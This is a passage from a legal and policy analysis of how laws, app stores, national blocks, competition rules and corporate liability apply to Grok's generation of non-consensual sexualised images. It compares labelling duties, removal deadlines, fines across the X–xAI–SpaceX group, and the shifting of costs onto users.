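A 2025 amendment adds duties for platforms with more than two million monthly users, starting on 1 January 2027. These platforms will have to check files for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users see what it shows, and not knowingly remove it where technically feasible. These duties address the loss of marks that the September audit of AI labels found. But a private watermark, such as TikTok's, may not count as a widely adopted standard, so other platforms might have no duty to look for it.

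India's amended rules for online intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026, impose the broadest labelling duties of the three. A service that lets people make synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures to prevent unlawful material, including non-consensual intimate imagery. It must also label other synthetic content and, where feasible, embed permanent information about its origin. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic uploads. A platform that knowingly allows breaches can lose its host immunity.

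| Law | At generation | At distribution |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks; businesses disclose their own deepfakes | No duty on a platform that only carries the content |
| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a detection tool | From 2027, read standard marks, show them to users and preserve them |
| India's 2026 rules | Prevent unlawful content; label and mark the rest | Ask uploaders, check their answers and label |

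An integrated company has both sets of duties in California and India. Complying should be easy for its own output, because it can design the mark and the detector together. India's rules also require reasonable measures to stop the generator making intimate fakes, and the EU's AI Act has had a similar requirement since 2 December through its separate ban on nudification tools. Prevention suits this problem better than labelling, because a clearly labelled fake nude can still harm the person it depicts.

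India also gives platforms only two hours to act on a victim's complaint about intimate images, and the rule covers partial nudity and altered pictures. The rule would have helped many of the women whom Grok depicted in bikinis. But the two-hour deadline leaves little time to tell a false complaint from a real one, so the risk of wrongful removal is greater than under the American rule.

Visible labels could complicate a criminal case in the United States. The Take It Down Act defines an AI-made "digital forgery" as one that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real picture. A defendant might argue that a prominent label makes the fake distinguishable. Courts should resist this argument, because otherwise people could lawfully publish humiliating fakes of someone as long as they labelled them.

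### Following one picture

Suppose a user replies to a woman's holiday photograph by asking Grok to remove her clothes, and the filter misses the request. When Grok makes the picture, the company can record the source photograph, the request and the account, add a hidden mark to the picture, and store a hash (a digital fingerprint) of it. European and Californian law require the mark but don't require the company to use it to prevent abuse.

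When Grok's account posts the picture, X can recognise it from those records even if the mark fails. X could hold the reply for review because the picture shows nudity and the requester did not post the original photograph.

If the woman finds the picture and sends a valid request, X has 48 hours to remove it. A thorough removal would delete the stored file as well as the post, which X did not always do in January. X could use the hash to find reposts and block new uploads. It could also use its generation records to find other edits of the photograph, and block Grok from making more. The Act requires reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, but not these other steps.

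This process fails when someone posts the picture on another platform. A screenshot loses the metadata, and the other platform may be unable to read an invisible watermark. It also lacks X's generation records, so it may not know that the picture is AI-made, let alone that X has removed it. The woman has to find the copy and send a new request, but she may never see the copy if people are sharing it in a private group.

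Sharing an image's hash, or digital fingerprint, can help stop the image from spreading to other platforms. X could send the hash to StopNCII, a service for adult victims, so that participating platforms could block the same image. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for images of minors. The FTC suggests that companies share hashes, but the Act doesn't require it. Li and colleagues also warned that edited versions can get past hash matching, so cropping an image may be enough to avoid a block.

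*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities that make AI-generated intimate images, concluded that action by platforms was necessary but insufficient without coordination between providers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identified 11 kinds of technology that support such images, from training datasets to payment processors. The removal duty applies mainly to the places where people publish them.

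Congress could require a company that removes an intimate image made by its own model to share the image's hash. The company already has the original file, so this would take little work, and other platforms could use the hash to look for copies without receiving the image. Sites that exist to publish fake nudes would probably ignore the hashes, but mainstream platforms could block many reposts before the person depicted had to find them.

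## Outside gatekeepers: app stores, national blocks and competition law

Other platforms can block a fake nude made by Grok, but only after it leaves X. On X, no independent company screens the image before users see it. The only outsiders that can intervene are companies and governments that control something Musk's group needs.

Ding and colleagues' map of the technologies that support such images includes app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. Musk's group owns the model, the tool and the platform, but it depends on Apple's and Google's app stores to put its apps on most phones. That makes the two stores possible gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, because they can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate.

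### The campaign against X and Grok

In January 2026 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the images. Both stores' rules already prohibited such content, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, a press release from Wyden's office. The senators also made a competition argument, writing that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims that a reviewed store is safer than direct downloads, both "in public and in court". Apple and Google rely partly on those claims to defend their control over phone apps. The senators added that the stores had been much quicker to remove apps for reporting immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

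The Get Grok Gone campaign sent its own letters to both companies. The letter to Apple, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations* (2026), cited rules against overtly sexual material and against services that people end up using primarily to objectify or bully others. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) cover objectionable content and user-generated content under separate headings, which roughly match the generation and distribution layers. The ban on sexual material fits Grok well, but the rule about a service's primary use is a poor fit for X because most people don't use X primarily to objectify others.

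The letter also quoted an apology that Grok had generated and treated it as an admission. The apology is weak evidence, since a chatbot can produce one without any record of what its developer did.

Google's rules were more specific than Apple's and banned apps that "claim to undress people", even as a joke. A general-purpose chatbot is not presented as doing this, but Google also prohibited sexual nudity more broadly.

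### Apple's private warning

Neither company removed X or Grok, but Apple was privately putting pressure on xAI, as it told the senators in a letter on 30 January. The public learned of this only in April, when NBC News obtained the letter.

The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple found both X and Grok in breach of its rules and asked for a plan to improve moderation. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough". After reviewing new versions of both apps, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version, which it considered substantially better.

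Apple judged X and the Grok app separately, although the same group owned both, so xAI couldn't use progress on X to excuse the app. The Amsterdam judge later took a different approach and ordered the platform companies to disconnect Grok if its developer failed to make it safe.

The Next Web attributed xAI's changing restrictions in January to the warning. The warning may have contributed, but xAI was also facing investigations, national blocks and terrible publicity. The published accounts don't date each rejection, so outsiders can't match the rejections to particular changes in Grok.

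Apple's approval also gave only limited assurance. The Delft researchers found Grok still making abusive images on X weeks later, and WIRED found sexualised videos on Grok in June. App stores review an app mainly when its developer submits a new version, but xAI can change its model or filters on its own servers without submitting anything. To act as a lasting check, a store would have to keep testing the service after approving the app.

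There is no public account of a similar warning from Google.

### What the stores gain and risk

Both stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so they can earn money from the apps they are supposed to police. In January the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched both stores for apps that could undress a woman in a photograph, and tested them with AI-made pictures of fictional women. Its report *Broken Promises* says that 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store could do this, including 38 in both. These apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes. At the highest commission, the stores' share would be about $35 million, though some of that came from people who used the apps for other things.

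In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026) cites a later and much larger Tech Transparency Project estimate of $3.9 billion. Sherman is a campaign director at UltraViolet, the group that led the January letter. The two figures almost certainly measure different things. Sherman counts Grok as a "nudify" app, so the larger total may include a great deal of ordinary spending on general-purpose AI.

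Even $35 million is a tiny sum for Apple and Google, and it didn't stop them from removing small apps after the Tech Transparency Project identified them. Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31. Apple, at least, negotiated privately over X and Grok instead. Small developers have little bargaining power, while removing X would have annoyed many of the stores' own customers.

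xAI's first response to the scandal could have increased the app store's income from Grok's image generation. X restricted the feature to subscribers, which xAI presented as a safeguard, but the store would normally have taken a commission on any subscription bought through the phone app.

The stores can also help people find these tools. When the Tech Transparency Project searched for "nudify" in Apple's store in January, the first result was a paid advert for an app that could undress women, followed by Grok. Its April follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, found that searches in both stores still directed users to undressing apps.

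Apple and Google also have their own AI products, including Google's Gemini, and Apple has built ChatGPT into its phones. This might make them more willing than a neutral store to remove a rival's chatbot, but the rivalry also makes removal legally risky. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* that Musk accused Apple in August 2025 of unfairly promoting ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store and called it an "unequivocal antitrust violation". X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI later that month. If Apple had removed Grok in January, Musk's lawyers could have cited the removal as further evidence of favouritism. This may help explain why Apple gave xAI several chances to fix the app.

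### The stores' legal shelter

American app stores have so far faced little legal risk for leaving harmful apps up. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over "pig butchering" apps on Google Play. In these scams, criminals win someone's trust, then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The plaintiffs accused Google of falsely advertising its store as safe, but the judge found that Section 230 barred their claims, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs can amend their complaint, and other judges do not have to follow the ruling.

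The decision shows that suing over a company's own promises does not always avoid Section 230. But Google's alleged promise concerned other people's apps, whereas Virginia and Oregon are suing SpaceX over what it said about its own generator.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has tried to get around the immunity by focusing on the stores' payment systems. In July, Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 face-swapping and "nudify" apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. He gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026), Chiu did not argue that hosting an app automatically makes a store liable for what the app does.

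This approach has some support. In September 2025 another federal judge in California, Edward Davila, let claims over casino-style apps proceed against Apple and Google, reasoning that processing payments differs from publishing content. He also allowed an immediate appeal. If higher courts agree with him, a store could be liable for selling a subscription to an app even if it is immune for listing the app. That would give stores a much stronger reason to examine apps like Grok, which charges for image generation.

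In October Apple tightened its rules to expressly require apps to prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. Another new rule targets developers who describe an innocent purpose during review and switch on nudification afterwards. Apple can remove the app and expel them from its developer programme.

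The duty to prevent such images is particularly relevant to an integrated company, because X cannot meet it by quickly deleting pictures that its own tool keeps making. But Sherman noted that Apple's policies already prohibited these apps, and a WIRED investigation soon afterwards found a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes. Both stores still offered Grok in early December.

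Removing X and Grok from the app stores would also have had a limited effect. People who had already installed the apps could generally have kept them, and anyone could have opened either service in a phone's browser. Grok would have been less convenient to use and xAI would have gained fewer new subscribers, but the generator would have kept running.

### Three national blocks

A government can block the website as well as the app. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all did this to Grok in January 2026.

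| Country | Blocked | Restored | Length | What the company offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 days | Written commitments to prevent misuse |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days | Additional safety measures |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days | Removal of specific tools that raised child safety concerns |

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator had already sent the companies formal notices. It objected that their replies depended mainly on user reports, and wanted safeguards that acted before users had to report abuse. The Philippines relied on its laws against child pornography and cybercrime.

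The Philippine block came two days after X announced that Grok's account would stop putting real people in revealing clothing. The announcement evidently did not satisfy the Philippine authorities, who obtained a more specific promise about the tools themselves. Although this block was the shortest, it seems to have achieved the most, at least in terms of what was promised.

None of the three governments appears to have published test results showing that the promised safeguards worked. AI Forensics could still generate sexualised images of individuals with Grok on 20 January, the day before the Philippines restored access, and the Delft study found continuing abuse on X after all three blocks had ended. Neither tested Grok from within these countries, where xAI could have applied stricter local settings. Even so, the governments gave up their main source of pressure when they lifted the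 blocks, and they gave the public no way to check the safeguards they had been promised.

In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for more than five weeks, until X had suspended the accounts the court had named, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. A judge could verify each of those steps, but a requirement to make the generator safe is much vaguer unless the government states which requests Grok must refuse and retests it later.

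Integration also makes it hard for a country to block an AI model without blocking the whole platform. If a country blocks Grok's website, Grok's public account can keep replying on X unless the company disables it there too. Blocking X would block those replies, but it would also cut off millions of people who have never used Grok. Users can get around either block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

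Neither Canada nor Britain blocked Grok or X. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, ruled out a ban on X. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, wanted "all options" available. An American congresswoman, Anna Paulina Luna, then called for sanctions if Britain went ahead with a ban. Blocking a platform severely restricts lawful speech, and a government that gets used to doing it may later do it for worse reasons.

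British law has an intermediate option. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to stop dealing with a platform, or internet providers to block it. These outside gatekeepers would then have to act, rather than choosing whether to. Ofcom had not sought such an order against X by early December.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act uses "gatekeeper" in a different sense. A gatekeeper under this law is a company that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on its services to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it meets two sets of thresholds:

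- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion
- a core service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, also for three years

In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers. The covered services include YouTube, Google Play, Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and TikTok. Alphabet, Meta and ByteDance also develop image or video models.

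X reached the numerical thresholds but argued that it should not count as a gatekeeper. After an investigation, the Commission agreed in October 2024 that X was not an important gateway for businesses to reach users. X has since merged with xAI and SpaceX and now has a much larger owner, but this alone should not change that conclusion, because the Commission based its decision on how businesses used X.

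Designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act would not have required X to make Grok safe. The Act bars gatekeepers from favouring their own services in rankings and requires them to offer businesses fair access to certain services and to let phone users install apps from outside the official store. A company could follow all these rules while its image generator digitally undressed people in photographs. Duties about harmful content come from the Digital Services Act, which already applies to X.

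The rule in the Act that bears most directly on an integrated developer requires a gatekeeper to get users' consent before combining their personal data from one of its main services with data from another. This rule may not prevent a platform from training its own model on its users' posts. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne held in a provisional ruling that Meta's plan to train AI on public posts did not combine data in the prohibited way. Even if the rule did restrict training, it would not stop a user from uploading a photograph for the model to edit.

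The Act could make app stores a weaker check in Europe. It requires Apple to apply fair and non-discriminatory conditions to developers. Apple could still remove Grok for making sexual images of real people if it enforced the same rule against other companies' apps. But the Act also requires Apple to allow rival stores on its phones, so Grok could return through one of them. In February 2025 an alternative store in the EU began offering a pornography app that Apple's own store would have refused, and Apple complained that European rules had forced it to allow this.

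Under the senators' argument about safety, Apple and Google's claim to control phone apps looks weaker if they fail to enforce their rules. But opening phones to more stores reduces any one store's power to keep out an abusive app, because rival stores would also need to refuse it, and some would probably compete by being more permissive.

### Would access for rival models help?

Competition authorities have a related dispute with Meta over AI assistants on WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from the service from January 2026, while its own assistant, Meta AI, remained. Meta argued that these chatbots strained systems it had built for businesses to talk to customers. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during its investigation, and the European Commission opened a case covering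 the rest of the European Economic Area. The Commission relied on the EU's ordinary ban on abusing a dominant position, not on the Digital Markets Act.

These competition cases also affect safety. If an integrated platform has to admit rival models, people can choose an assistant with better safeguards, which helps users who want accurate answers or more privacy. But that choice doesn't protect a woman whose photograph someone else uploads to abuse, because the abuser chooses the model and will prefer one that complies.

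A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose an abuser sends the same request to every model on a platform, and the models' decisions are independent. The chance that at least one complies is:

Chance of success = 1 − (share blocked by model A × share blocked by model B × …)

If a platform has one model that blocks 90% of abusive requests, an abuser succeeds 10% of the time. If it has three such models and the abuser tries each request on all three, the success rate rises to about 27%. If one of the three blocks only half, it rises to almost 60%. In practice, a request that gets past one filter will often get past another, so adding similar models would increase the risk by less. But adding one permissive model makes the platform at least as unsafe as that model.

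Giving rival models access could still restore part of the missing check if the platform sets safety conditions for every model. A platform usually has less reason to protect a rival's tool than its own, so it may act quickly when the rival's tool makes abusive images. It may also exaggerate a safety problem to exclude a competitor, as Musk might well have alleged if Apple had removed Grok. Competition authorities would need to let platforms exclude unsafe models while checking that safety was the real reason.

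The most useful condition would require the platform to apply the same published tests to its own model as to outside assistants. If X required outside assistants to refuse requests to undress real people but let Grok fulfil them, a rejected rival would have the evidence and a commercial reason to complain. This could expose a double standard that an individual victim would struggle to prove. The condition would not help if X set a low standard for everyone, so a regulator would still have to decide what the tests should require.

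## Which legal entity pays, and who the cost is passed to

Safety tests, bans and removal deadlines work only if someone loses money by ignoring them. When the "one company" is a chain of companies, the penalty may fall on a subsidiary that has few assets or no control over the model. A penalty changes the product only if it affects whoever decides what the model will refuse to make.

Musk makes that decision for his group. Before its share sale, SpaceX disclosed that he would hold about 92% of a special class of shares, and only owners of those shares can remove the chairman and chief executive. Other shareholders therefore bear part of any fine but cannot replace the person responsible. They can sell their shares, which would hurt Musk too because much of his wealth depends on the share price.

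### Group liability in Europe and the United States

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The rule on fines does not specify how much of a corporate group counts as the "provider". In competition law, EU judges have long looked beyond individual companies, and in Akzo Nobel v Commission (2009) the Court of Justice confirmed that a parent owning all of a subsidiary is presumed to direct its conduct, so the Commission can fine both. If the same approach applies to platforms, a group cannot lower its maximum fine by putting the platform in a small subsidiary.

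In American law, by contrast, each corporation answers for its own debts by default. In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), a case about pollution from a chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary. A court can "pierce the corporate veil", or ignore the separation between the companies, if the owner has abused it, for instance by using the subsidiary to commit fraud. A parent is also liable for what it does itself, such as running the plant with its own staff. But courts presume that someone who holds posts at both companies is acting for the subsidiary when working on its business.

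That presumption would help SpaceX if a plaintiff argued that Musk set Grok's limits as head of the whole group. SpaceX has an even simpler defence for last winter's images, because it bought xAI and X on 2 February 2026, after the surge. It has since restated its accounts as if it had always owned both companies, but this accounting change does not make it liable for their earlier conduct. Plaintiffs have a better argument about later images, especially because Musk announced in May that xAI would stop being a separate company.

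The choice of defendant may also affect punitive damages in the victims' suits. The two California class actions that SpaceX described name only xAI companies, while Baltimore also sued X Corp. and SpaceX. In California, a jury setting punitive damages considers what the defendant can afford. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, so a jury might award less against xAI alone than against its parent.

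Brazil's Supreme Court went much further in August 2024, when it froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations by X. SpaceX complained to investors that it did not own X at the time and that the two were connected only through Musk. The freeze put pressure on Musk, who controlled both companies, but also hurt SpaceX shareholders who had no stake in X. The merger has weakened that objection, because SpaceX's shareholders now own X too.

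### Who had to pay the December 2025 fine

The €120 million fine on X of 5 December 2025 was the Commission's first for a breach of the Digital Services Act, according to PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). It consisted of three fines, including €45 million for the blue checkmarks, Eunews (2025) reported. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that anyone could pay for a checkmark, which exposed users to impersonation and other scams. None of the three breaches involved Grok.

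According to SpaceX, the Commission imposed the fine on X and its Irish company, on xAI, and on Musk personally. It presumably included xAI as X's owner since March, not as Grok's developer. SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, are not on the list. By naming Musk, the Commission avoided the main weakness of penalties on companies, which is that the person in charge may lose very little.

All four challenged the decision at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. If the judges uphold the choice of addressees, the Commission will have a strong precedent for pursuing the owners of X in the open Grok case. If they reject it, a future fine might fall on the Irish company alone. Because that company is "unlimited", its shareholders can still be liable for its debts if it is wound up, although a shareholder may itself be a company with limited liability.

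### Six per cent of whose revenue?

The maximum fine depends heavily on how much of the group counts as the provider. SpaceX reports X and xAI as one segment, so the best available figure for X alone is that segment's 2023 revenue. Nearly all of it must have come from X, because xAI was only founded that year. From March 2025, xAI's group turnover included X's.

| Whose turnover counts | Annual revenue | Maximum fine at 6% |
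|---|---|---|
| X alone (2023, approximate) | $2.96 billion | $178 million |
| xAI, including X (2025) | $3.20 billion | $192 million |
| SpaceX, including both (2025) | $18.67 billion | $1.12 billion |

Counting SpaceX makes the maximum penalty almost six times as high. The merger may therefore have greatly increased the group's exposure in Europe for what Grok had already done.

X and xAI together had revenue of $2.62 billion in 2024, the relevant year for the December fine. If only those two companies counted, the same arithmetic gives a maximum of $157 million. The actual fine was about $140 million, nearly 90% of that. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the amount reflected the nature, gravity and duration of the breaches, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Fines Musk's X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*. A maximum based on X and xAI alone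 would have left the Commission little room to impose larger fines for worse breaches. On 2025 revenue, it could have fined them at most about a third more for millions of sexualised images than it did for checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data.

The maximum fine for a decision in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, which is growing quickly. SpaceX took in $7.81 billion in the second quarter, including $2.56 billion from AI, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). A full year at that rate would put the maximum fine at about $1.9 billion for SpaceX, or $610 million for its AI segment. But $1.6 billion of the quarter's AI revenue came from cloud services agreements, as SiliconANGLE reported. Excluding that revenue, the maximum for the segment would be about $230 million. A turnover cap is therefore a crude measure,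 since it can rise when a company rents out more computers, even if its platform does no more harm.

The Act also lets the Commission charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with a decision. On 2025 figures, the maximum is about $440,000 a day for X and xAI, or $2.6 million for SpaceX. The Amsterdam court's maximum for all three companies was €300,000 a day.

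Group turnover should not by itself make the fine larger. X could reasonably object that rocket launches and satellite internet have nothing to do with its moderation, but the 6% is only a ceiling, and the Commission must choose a proportionate amount. In the worked example, the best charge equalled the harm, whatever the company's size. Group turnover is useful mainly because it keeps the ceiling from falling below the harm.

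### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares on 12 June 2026. In its filing for the sale, it warned that Grok's more permissive settings, the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode, carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It said the modes could lead to lawsuits, lost advertisers and limits on where it could sell its products, and that new laws might force it to restrict or drop the modes. It said it offered them to give users more flexibility and control.

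Companies list many risks in such documents, and Satter, Wang and Dastin pointed out that SpaceX did not necessarily expect each one to happen. The warning still helps people suing over later images, because the company can hardly argue that it did not foresee them. It is weaker evidence of what the company knew in December 2025. It may also protect SpaceX against shareholders who claim the company did not tell them about the risk.

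The filing is much less informative about what the images might cost. At the end of 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for legal losses it considered probable and could reasonably estimate. Minnesota's lawyers later told a court that this money was for Grok victims' claims "and other claims", but SpaceX did not break the total down by case. The filing also describes the Commission's fine and a patent award of $172 million, including interest, against Twitter. Together these would take up almost 60% of the reserve if it covered both in full. The lawsuits over Grok's images did not begin until January, and SpaceX said it could not yet estimate its possible losses in other matters.

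By August the reserve had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026), although more victims had sued in the meantime. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists disputes over privacy, patents and content moderation alongside the deepfake cases. The reserve is therefore poor evidence of what SpaceX expects to pay for Grok's images. It does show why uncertain law deters weakly, since a company need not record a reserve for a loss until the loss is probable and the company can estimate it.

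Investors may also have lacked information about how xAI was run. SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders, complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX had not mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

### Passing the cost to users

The company can also try to make users pay. Musk moved toward this in January when he promised to treat people who prompt a model for illegal content as if they had uploaded it.

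xAI went further with its July lawsuit against a Grok user, which Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported nine days after victims' lawyers had filed their expanded class action over similar images. A suit against a user can help a company present itself as another victim of the abuse. It could also backfire, because the user's lawyers could demand records of how Grok handled his requests and how long xAI took to stop him.

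Contract terms shift costs less visibly. X requires users to sue in northern Texas, which makes a case more expensive for anyone who lives far away. According to Law360, xAI failed to move a Grok user's privacy suit there only because of how Grok's screens presented the terms. xAI can fix that by redesigning the screens, but the terms still could not bind a woman who has never used Grok and whose photograph somebody else uploaded.

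### Why users' guilt does not settle the company's share

There is a good case for holding users responsible. They choose the victim, and many of them know what they are doing. If only companies paid, an abuser with money could do serious harm without paying anything. Repeat offenders were responsible for more than half of the cases in the Delft study, so action against a fairly small group could have prevented many of those cases.

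Punishing users after the event can't prevent their first abusive picture, though. Even if X had permanently suspended all 839 users in that study straight after their first abusive request, 839 of the 1,526 pictures (55%) would still have existed. A better filter could have stopped some of those first requests.

Victims also have trouble finding the person to sue. More than half do not know who made the images, according to evidence from RAINN that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited in court. The company is much better placed to identify users, but a victim may need a court order to get their names. Some users will also have no money to pay damages.

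In the worked example, if users paid for all the harm and the company paid nothing, the company would have no reason to adopt safeguards. Each abusive request would do the full 10 units of harm. The threat of lawsuits against users would have to deter about 43% of abusive requests to match the result of making the integrated company liable. That might be possible among subscribers who use their real names, but seems unlikely for anonymous users abroad.

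Blaming the user can still reduce what the company owes. In California negligence cases, a defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for harm such as humiliation. If a jury put 80% of the blame on the user, xAI would owe 20% of those damages, and the victim would have to recover the rest from the user, whom she might never find. If the integrated company in the worked example expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm, it would block about 15% of requests instead of two-thirds, and the total cost would rise from 5,667 to about 7,860.

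A legislature could make the developer compensate the victim in full and then let it recover a share from the user, much as the GDPR does between data controllers. If the user could not pay, the loss would fall on the company that had accepted them as a customer and made the picture, instead of on the woman in it.
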